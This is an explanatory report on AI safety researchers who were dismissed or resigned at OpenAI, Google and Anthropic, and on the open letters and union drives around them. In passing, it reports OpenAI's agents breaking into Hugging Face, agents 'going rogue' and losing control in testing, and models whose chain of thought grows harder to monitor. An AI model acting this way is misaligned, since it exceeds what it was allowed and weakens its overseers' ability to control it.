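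Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors. He said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or to raise safety concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that its policies on sensitive information were already clear. Its published policy forbids unauthorised disclosure to third parties but contains no procedure for getting permission to talk to an evaluator.

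The policy does let employees report to an "outside authority" without telling OpenAI first. It defines an outside authority as a government body, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, so METR and Redwood Research don't qualify. An OpenAI employee therefore needs the company's permission to show METR a confidential test result, but can report the danger to California's Attorney General without permission.

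## What happened to people who raised concerns and were dismissed?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and many outsiders assumed it was punishing them for their warnings. Google and OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In each case the company gave a different reason, and no published court ruling has settled who was right.

### Timnit Gebru at Google, 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. In November Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She wrote that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had objected. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff in an email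 to an internal mailing list. On 2 December Google accepted what it called her resignation, with immediate effect, and cited that email. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied that reviewers had never checked his own papers for anything except sensitive material. The published emails don't show whether Google would have been as strict with a paper that praised its products.

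### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, April 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 after an internal investigation into leaks. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted them among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company.

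Aschenbrenner gave his side that June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident he shared the memo with some board members, and OpenAI gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak involved a different document, about safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed a sensitive detail first and that OpenAI staff often consulted outsiders this way. He also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

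OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Both sides accept that he raised concerns, and he admits sending a document outside the company. They disagree about whether the document contained anything confidential and how much the memo affected the decision to dismiss him. Even if his account is entirely right, he might have had no legal claim, because weak security isn't necessarily illegal and California had not yet passed SB 53.

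### The executive who opposed "adult mode", January 2026

"Adult mode" was a planned ChatGPT setting for sexual content. A senior OpenAI safety executive warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the advocacy group Demand Progress about a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI dismissed her in January, and the Journal published the story on 10 February.

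OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The public has seen neither the complaint nor the evidence for it. The date of the complaint would help show whether the firing was retaliation, which is less likely if he complained before she objected to the launch and more likely if a manager went looking for complaints afterwards. OpenAI may have good reason to protect the employee's privacy, but secrecy would also help a company that had exaggerated a complaint. It is also possible that the complaint was genuine but OpenAI would have been more lenient with someone who supported the launch.

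### Three researchers and a leak investigation

There is more public evidence about the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should keep this reasoning readable. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI and three of its rivals.

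At OpenAI, Korbak investigated why the reasoning of models like GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for behaviour their developers hadn't intended. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it.

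The Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times gives the fullest account. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed models that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni posted a link to it in a company Slack channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

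Meanwhile, METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact for the inquiry. He argued internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. METR published its report on 26 August.

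On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the story "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak, and its security team questioned Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that Greenblatt was the leaker and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. They asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

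The Journal broke the news on Thursday, 1 October. OpenAI did not name the researchers or the outside organisation, but said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", Common Dreams reported.

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. A week later, in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source and said they didn't know who was. They also said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people can't monitor. That damage is a fairly good reason to doubt that they leaked to a journalist, but it doesn't settle whether they told Greenblatt too much. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information, not of being The Information's source.

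### What OpenAI told each of them

The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons and put none of the details in writing. The table combines their letter, the Journal's interviews and the posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
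| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation | Signal was not an approved channel, but it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had authorisation, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details | The same |
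| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The company had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI's comment about Wang is puzzling. If her access to the inbox was not a problem, OpenAI must object to something else, perhaps what it thinks happened to an email she saw. She says she shared nothing from it. The researchers said there was also a rumour about someone sharing a board-level memo. They called it a mistaken assumption and said OpenAI had never asked them about it.

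OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That would be more serious than sending a few messages on the wrong app, but OpenAI has not described the other violations.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October, the researchers published their letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, but they did not ask for their jobs back.

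In an X post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had warned for months about the loss of monitoring and believed OpenAI had fired him for doing so. Balesni wrote on X that he thought OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

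OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement carried in full by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. They wrote that OpenAI forgave mistakes made in good faith and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said they had supported the three researchers' work and valued their willingness to challenge ideas. They gave no further details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

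Two days earlier, a research leader had told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The memo is weak evidence about the motive for the dismissals, because OpenAI would say it supported the recommendations whether or not it did, as thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a blog commentary largely sympathetic to the three, pointed out. The commentary also accepted that a company with good reasons for a dismissal might have legal, ethical and practical difficulties in publishing them. For example, an employer that listed someone's alleged misconduct could face a defamation claim.

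### Lawmakers and later evidence

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had responded to the first report by accusing OpenAI of "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent Sam Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

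The lawmakers' letter also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI could strengthen its case by showing that it treated those two employees well afterwards.

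Casar had also questioned OpenAI about the break-in in August. In a passage published by Casar's office, the lawmakers noted that OpenAI's reply had pointed to the METR and Redwood assessments. OpenAI had used those assessments as evidence of its openness about a month before it dismissed its own technical contact for them. This makes it harder to claim that contact with METR was unwelcome in itself, though it doesn't show that Korbak followed the rules.

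The lawmakers belonged to the minority party and couldn't compel an answer. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so it is not a retaliation case. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored its own safety policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves this, it will support the view that outside scrutiny was badly needed, but it won't show why OpenAI dismissed three particular people. The lawsuit could still make internal messages about the METR inquiry public.

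The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR was one of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The researchers still thought the new terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noting that the assessors would have no access to Slack and that METR's first study would cover a single training run. OpenAI may have limited the access to protect its secrets, to avoid criticism, or both.

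None of these accounts describes a lawsuit or a formal retaliation complaint by the three. It is too early to conclude much from this, since they would have three years to sue under California's general whistleblower law.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Confidentiality rules are often so broad that an employer can find a violation when it looks for one. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive details before showing a document to outsiders, and that this was normal at OpenAI at the time. Such an informal practice gives employees little protection. Their manager may have encouraged it, but the company can start enforcing the written policy against it at any time.

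An employer can also give a true reason for a dismissal while hiding another. Suppose a company discovers that ten employees broke its rules by discussing work with outsiders on Signal. It dismisses the two who had criticised a product launch and warns the other eight. The company's explanation is accurate, but the criticism seems to have determined who was dismissed. The two can show this only if they learn about the other eight. Even then, the company might reply, perhaps correctly, that the dismissed employees' messages were more sensitive.

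Reasons given only in conversation are difficult to test. Korbak said OpenAI never told him what he had said to METR that broke the rules, or when he had said it. Without those details, he can't look for the message, explain its context or find any manager who approved it. A vague explanation also lets an employer add new reasons later without obviously contradicting itself. But lawyers often advise employers to say little because anything a manager says in a tense meeting may turn up in court, so even an employer with a good case may be vague.

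Most of the evidence also stays with the company. A dismissed employee immediately loses access to her email and Slack accounts, including any messages that praised her work or gave her permission. Copying them beforehand may break the rules. After Gebru left Google, Margaret Mitchell, who co-led her team, reportedly ran a program to search her own messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Even a state can have trouble getting records. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

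Employees who bring claims often lose. Law professor Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 US Labor Department decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. Many lost on legal points, such as missing a deadline or working for a company the Act didn't cover, so losing didn't necessarily mean the accusation was false. The figures also leave out private settlements, which may include some of the strongest cases.

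### What would show pretext in the October case?

The timing somewhat supports the researchers' account. OpenAI dismissed them about five weeks after METR published its embarrassing report, while they were campaigning against designs that might have given the company a commercial advantage. OpenAI gave them no written details, and its comment that Wang's email access was not itself a problem is hard to reconcile with the reason she says she was given.

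Other facts favour OpenAI. The Information's story gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to look for a leak, and some of the researchers had been sending disappearing messages to the man it suspected. OpenAI had tolerated blunt criticism before. Korbak had posted on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Hundreds of their colleagues signed the pacing petition, and there are no reports of mass dismissals among them.

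All three were well-known advocates of safety, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem. People who care about safety are more likely to talk to outside safety groups, so an honest investigation of a leak to such a group would also involve questioning many of the company's critics.

Several records could change the picture:

- **The rules in force that summer.** A clear ban on Signal that the researchers knew about would help OpenAI, especially if it had enforced the ban before. It would help the researchers if OpenAI wrote the rule after the METR inquiry or if their managers used Signal for similar conversations.
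- **The treatment of other employees.** The security team questioned more than three people. If others had done much the same thing and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.
- **The messages.** OpenAI would have a strong case if it could show that one of the researchers had sent Greenblatt secret details of a model's design. If the messages have disappeared for good, OpenAI may be unable to prove what they contained, and the researchers may be unable to prove that they were harmless.
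- **Balesni's authorisation.** It matters who gave it, which version of the proposal it covered and whether it allowed him to send a document or only to talk.
- **Discussions among the people who made the decision.** An email complaining that Korbak kept demanding more access for METR would point to retaliation. A careful comparison with earlier breaches, with no mention of his opinions, would point away from it.

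These records might show both a real breach and an improper motive. Under California law, the outcome could then depend on whether OpenAI proved that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway.

They would also need to show they had made a protected disclosure. Talking to METR probably doesn't qualify, because METR is neither their employer nor a public authority. Their internal warnings might qualify if they had reasonable cause to believe the loss of monitoring created a catastrophic risk or broke OpenAI's published safety plan. A court could therefore reject their claim without deciding whether OpenAI had dismissed them for being critics.

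### The effect on colleagues

Korbak said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and Wang warned the remaining staff that they "could be next, without being told why", as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, reminded people at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

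This evidence comes from testimony, mostly by the dismissed researchers. They know the people involved, but they have an obvious interest in the dispute, and frightened colleagues are probably more likely to contact them than contented ones. OpenAI, which also has an interest, says that staff argue about safety every day, often fiercely. Current employees made almost no public comment in the first days. They may have been afraid, or they may have thought that they didn't know enough or that the matter was private.

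The fear is plausible even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so she may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The dismissals didn't silence everyone, since insiders still spoke to Axios for its November story. But if the dismissals led people to talk anonymously to journalists instead of to evaluators, OpenAI would have even less control over its secrets.

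OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing the number of safety concerns raised before and after October, though a drop might only mean there were fewer problems to report.

### How often do whistleblowers suffer retaliation?

Nobody has measured the rate of retaliation in AI companies. Studies of other workplaces give very different figures, largely because they count different people.

| Study | Design | Result |
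|---|---|---|
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) | 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, 1996–2004 | In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged dismissal, resignation under pressure or a major change in duties |
| US Merit Systems Protection Board, *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) | Survey of about 42,000 federal employees in 2010 | About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or acts of reprisal |
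| Brown and colleagues, *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008) | Survey of 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies | 22% of whistleblowers said managers or colleagues had treated them badly |
| Ethics Resource Center, *National Business Ethics Survey* (2013) | Survey of more than 6,000 American private-sector workers | 21% of those who reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation |

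Dyck and colleagues studied major scandals in which the whistleblower's name became public. Their 82% figure excludes people who stayed anonymous and people whose company quietly fixed the problem. The surveys include many smaller matters, such as a false expense claim mentioned to a supervisor. A researcher who tells her manager about a failed test is probably closer to the people in the surveys, while one who publicly accuses her company of endangering the world is closer to those Dyck and colleagues studied.

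All four studies depend on what whistleblowers reported or alleged. Some whistleblowers may have mistaken an ordinary bad review for punishment, and others may have suffered retaliation without recognising it. The surveys also cover only current staff, so they miss people who have lost their jobs and may undercount the worst cases.

Survey methods can greatly change the measured rate of retaliation. Later American surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, the new name of the Ethics Resource Center, put the rate at 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, almost four times the rate seven years earlier. It is hard to believe that retaliation itself grew that much, so changes in the survey probably explain part of the increase.

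## What have public resignations and open letters achieved?

A researcher who resigns publicly can give her own reasons to colleagues, legislators and prospective employees. Giving up a salary and unvested equity also suggests that she means what she says, though she may still be wrong. When a researcher resigns quietly, most outsiders never hear about it, and her managers can explain her departure however they like.

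### What someone can say on the way out

Unless a non-disparagement clause stops her, a departing researcher can explain why she is leaving, give her opinion of the company, and compare its published promises with its known conduct. She usually can't publish the test result that changed her mind, so outsiders have to take part of her warning on trust.

Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes his campaign inside the company at length. Turner declines to recount a private lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and relies on what Dean did in public. He repeats only the parts of a staff petition that The New York Times had already reported, because he had told colleagues the petition was not public. But he does publish a message he had posted in an internal channel, which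 a broadly worded NDA might cover.

### Jan Leike leaves OpenAI

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Transformer noted that OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its total. Leike gave no figures, so readers could suspect that OpenAI had broken its promise but couldn't tell by how much.

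By resigning, Leike gave up the leadership of his team and any unvested equity. On 17 May, the day he published his reasons, OpenAI said it was closing the team and moving its work into other research groups. The team had just lost both its leaders, so OpenAI might have closed it even if he had said nothing.

Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a board safety committee that included Altman. Leike's criticism may have contributed, but Vox had also just exposed the company's exit agreements. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, the same month and continued his research there.

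### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to NDTV, he left before his Anthropic equity had vested.

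Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its safety work sincere but came to believe that, without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story.

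Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces much of his thread in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to build the technology first because nobody else would do it responsibly. He asked researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or use this moment to demand different conditions. The thread contains hardly any technical detail, and he didn't need to describe an unreleased model to make his argument.

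Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His admission about the plan is better evidence than his personal estimate of the risk, because he runs some of the relevant research and had no obvious reason to make his employer look worse.

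A lot happened in the same week, and Coxon may not have caused all of it. The table relies mainly on *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times.

| Event in September 2026 | Connection to Coxon's statement |
|---|---|
| Hubinger agrees in public | Direct, since he was replying to Coxon |
| Legislators from both parties call for new AI rules | Strong; Reuters reported that they were responding to his concerns |
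| Anthropic says it will keep testing for dangerous capabilities and wants to work with the industry on the pace of releases | Probably a response, though its leaders had already called for a slower pace |
| OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | Unclear; some of its own agents had recently gone rogue |
| Senator Josh Hawley questions OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in | Weak; the break-in happened in July |
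| California's governor signs a law on independent AI auditors | None shown; the legislature had already passed the bill |
| Dario Amodei publishes an essay on pacing AI development | Unclear; he had signed a similar statement in July |

Reuters also reported a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company staff had received, including from lawmakers who rarely engage forcefully with AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House. But two senators had started writing a bill on AI risks before Coxon resigned, and Congress had not passed a new AI safety law by the start of December. Coxon seems to have drawn attention to the problem when politicians were ready to listen. He accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

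### Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori leave Google DeepMind

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that the Pentagon had no enforceable duty to respect those limits.

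Andreas Kirsch resigned in early October. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI and little ability to see what it was doing. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* adds that he thought current models were not robust enough for such work.

Sofia Liguori resigned later that month, after three years at the company. She worked on routing electricity through power grids. In an account by HR NEWS, she says she first learned of Google's cloud contract with Israel when the company fired American staff for protesting against it in 2024. She considered leaving then but instead spent a year organising colleagues. She accused Google of complicity in a genocide in Gaza. Israel strongly denies committing genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its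 technology is being used to harm civilians.

Liguori's fears differ from Coxon's. She objects to what people choose to do with AI now, and thinks talk of rogue models distracts from those choices.

Kirsch and Liguori gave up jobs at one of Britain's few frontier laboratories and risked a lawsuit under the lifetime ban on criticism in DeepMind contracts. Google replied that it has strict policies to prevent retaliation, according to Paul (2026) in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*.

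The resignations probably helped change the contracts, since Google softened the ban within two weeks of the pair speaking out. The accounts of their resignations describe no change to the Pentagon deal. Google had little to lose by changing the contracts, whereas giving up the deal would have cost it money and angered the government.

### Google staff and military work, 2018 to 2026

Google employees once stopped a military contract. In 2018 the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Staff then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel it and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed the letter, and several resigned.

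Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. According to Turner, those principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract later that year. But Google removed both commitments in February 2025, less than seven years after making them. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent organiser, left in 2019, and a colleague called her a victim of retaliation, according to Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019).

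Later protests achieved less. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, TIME reported, but Google kept selling to armed forces. That April it fired about 28 people after sit-ins over the Israeli contract, though the protesters' group put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had been directly involved in disrupting its offices, while some of those fired said many of the others had never entered the buildings.

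In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". About 250 Google researchers signed Turner's petition asking Dean to fight for them. In March, Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the brief, together with memories of Maven, made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. The researchers may therefore have slowed Google's deal with the Pentagon, but they didn't stop it.

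Nearly 600 employees signed another letter in April, this time to Pichai, asking Google to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. Google has nearly 195,000 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, so the first 600 signatories were about 0.3% of its workforce. They were a much larger share of the people who build Gemini, but Google's leaders could still reason that most staff had not objected.

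Refusing had also become riskier since 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and Google had seen how the government treated Anthropic. Staff at OpenAI achieved slightly more. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then called his Pentagon deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. It is unclear how much of this was due to staff and how much to customers.

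### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The most successful employee letter in the industry supported a chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

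Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Unlike the Google protesters, the staff had nearly all signed, could move to another employer together, and worked for a company that would have been worth little without them. Many also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares.

Transformer noted that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe apparently did not sign the employees' letter, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May. The employees' revolt made the board less able to restrain management, at least for a while, because any director who considered dismissing Altman again would have to expect the same response. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that his conduct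 did not require his removal. The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators relevant information confidentially.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,100 people signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch in July 2026. Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* lists among them Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and warned that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.

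Junior researchers take less risk in signing a statement when their company's founders have signed it too, which probably helped this one attract so many names. Signing was also easy because the signatories asked for an option to slow down and set no date, speed limit or penalty, so a company could endorse the statement and keep training its next model.

The statement helped make the idea respectable. Amodei used almost the same title for his September essay, and Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. But this was far from an agreement that would let one company check whether another had slowed down.

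### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to gain a more lasting form of power. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the company voted by 98% to seek recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. The vote covered only CWU members, as Google pointed out, so it doesn't show what most staff wanted. According to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, recognition would cover about 1,000 people. The workers made four main demands:

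- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the return of the old pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics body;
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Talks with the company failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED story. A CWU officer said management had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith throughout.

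Google has been more accommodating elsewhere in Britain, where new employment rules give unions a right of access to workplaces. It has agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 employees. UA.News' *Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees* reports that the agreement doesn't apply to DeepMind.

On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that about 1,200 London staff would soon vote on union recognition. If the unions win, Google will have to recognise them, but compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers only bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The unions would still have to persuade Google to discuss military contracts or a right to refuse work. They would be in a stronger position because they could legally organise a strike over an employment dispute and would meet management regularly.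 Liguori now thinks petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike in 2026.

### Should a worried researcher stay or leave?

People who stay keep their access to information and decision-makers. Turner could message Dean and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, because he worked there. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and independent review, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, which Turner accepts as evidence that its ethics review sometimes works. Hubinger's comments about Anthropic carried more weight because he was still doing the work he described.

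Hassabis has made a similar case for himself, telling his biographer that he first wanted safety arrangements that didn't depend on trust, but later decided to build trust and keep his influence over decisions. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, replies that this influence produced no binding limits in the Pentagon contract, which was perhaps the clearest test of it there would ever be. Senior policy staff never gave Turner an evaluation of his proposal. Google told Business Insider that it had been receptive to his ideas.

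Turner's evidence is strong on this one contract, but it can't show what would have happened if the objectors had left earlier. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Leaving freed Turner to tell the whole story, but he published it in July, about three months after Google signed the contract.

Some researchers stay because they expect that if they left, a less careful person would replace them or a less careful company would get ahead. Coxon objects that staff at every company can reason this way, so they all keep racing while privately wishing that everyone would stop. The argument for staying is stronger for a researcher who can delay an unsafe launch than for one who mainly makes the next model more capable.

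Departures can also change the makeup of the staff. An anonymous DeepMind employee warned of a "changing of the guard", with new recruits replacing those who oppose military work. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, worked on its December 2023 announcement of grants for safety research, and only three of them were still at the company by May 2024.

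A count of departures leaves out the views of those who stay or join. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition for pacing, so concern about safety had clearly survived the departures. People who leave can also be useful elsewhere. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the same time and founded Anthropic, which later refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic also became a competitor in the race that Coxon complains about.

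### Why scarce talent gives staff power

An AI company can't quickly replace the few people who know how to design and train its best models. Turner thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might concede if ten of its stars threatened to. He hoped Dean alone would be enough, since Dean was helping to lead the Gemini project and could have worked anywhere. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, so nobody knows whether a threat would have worked.

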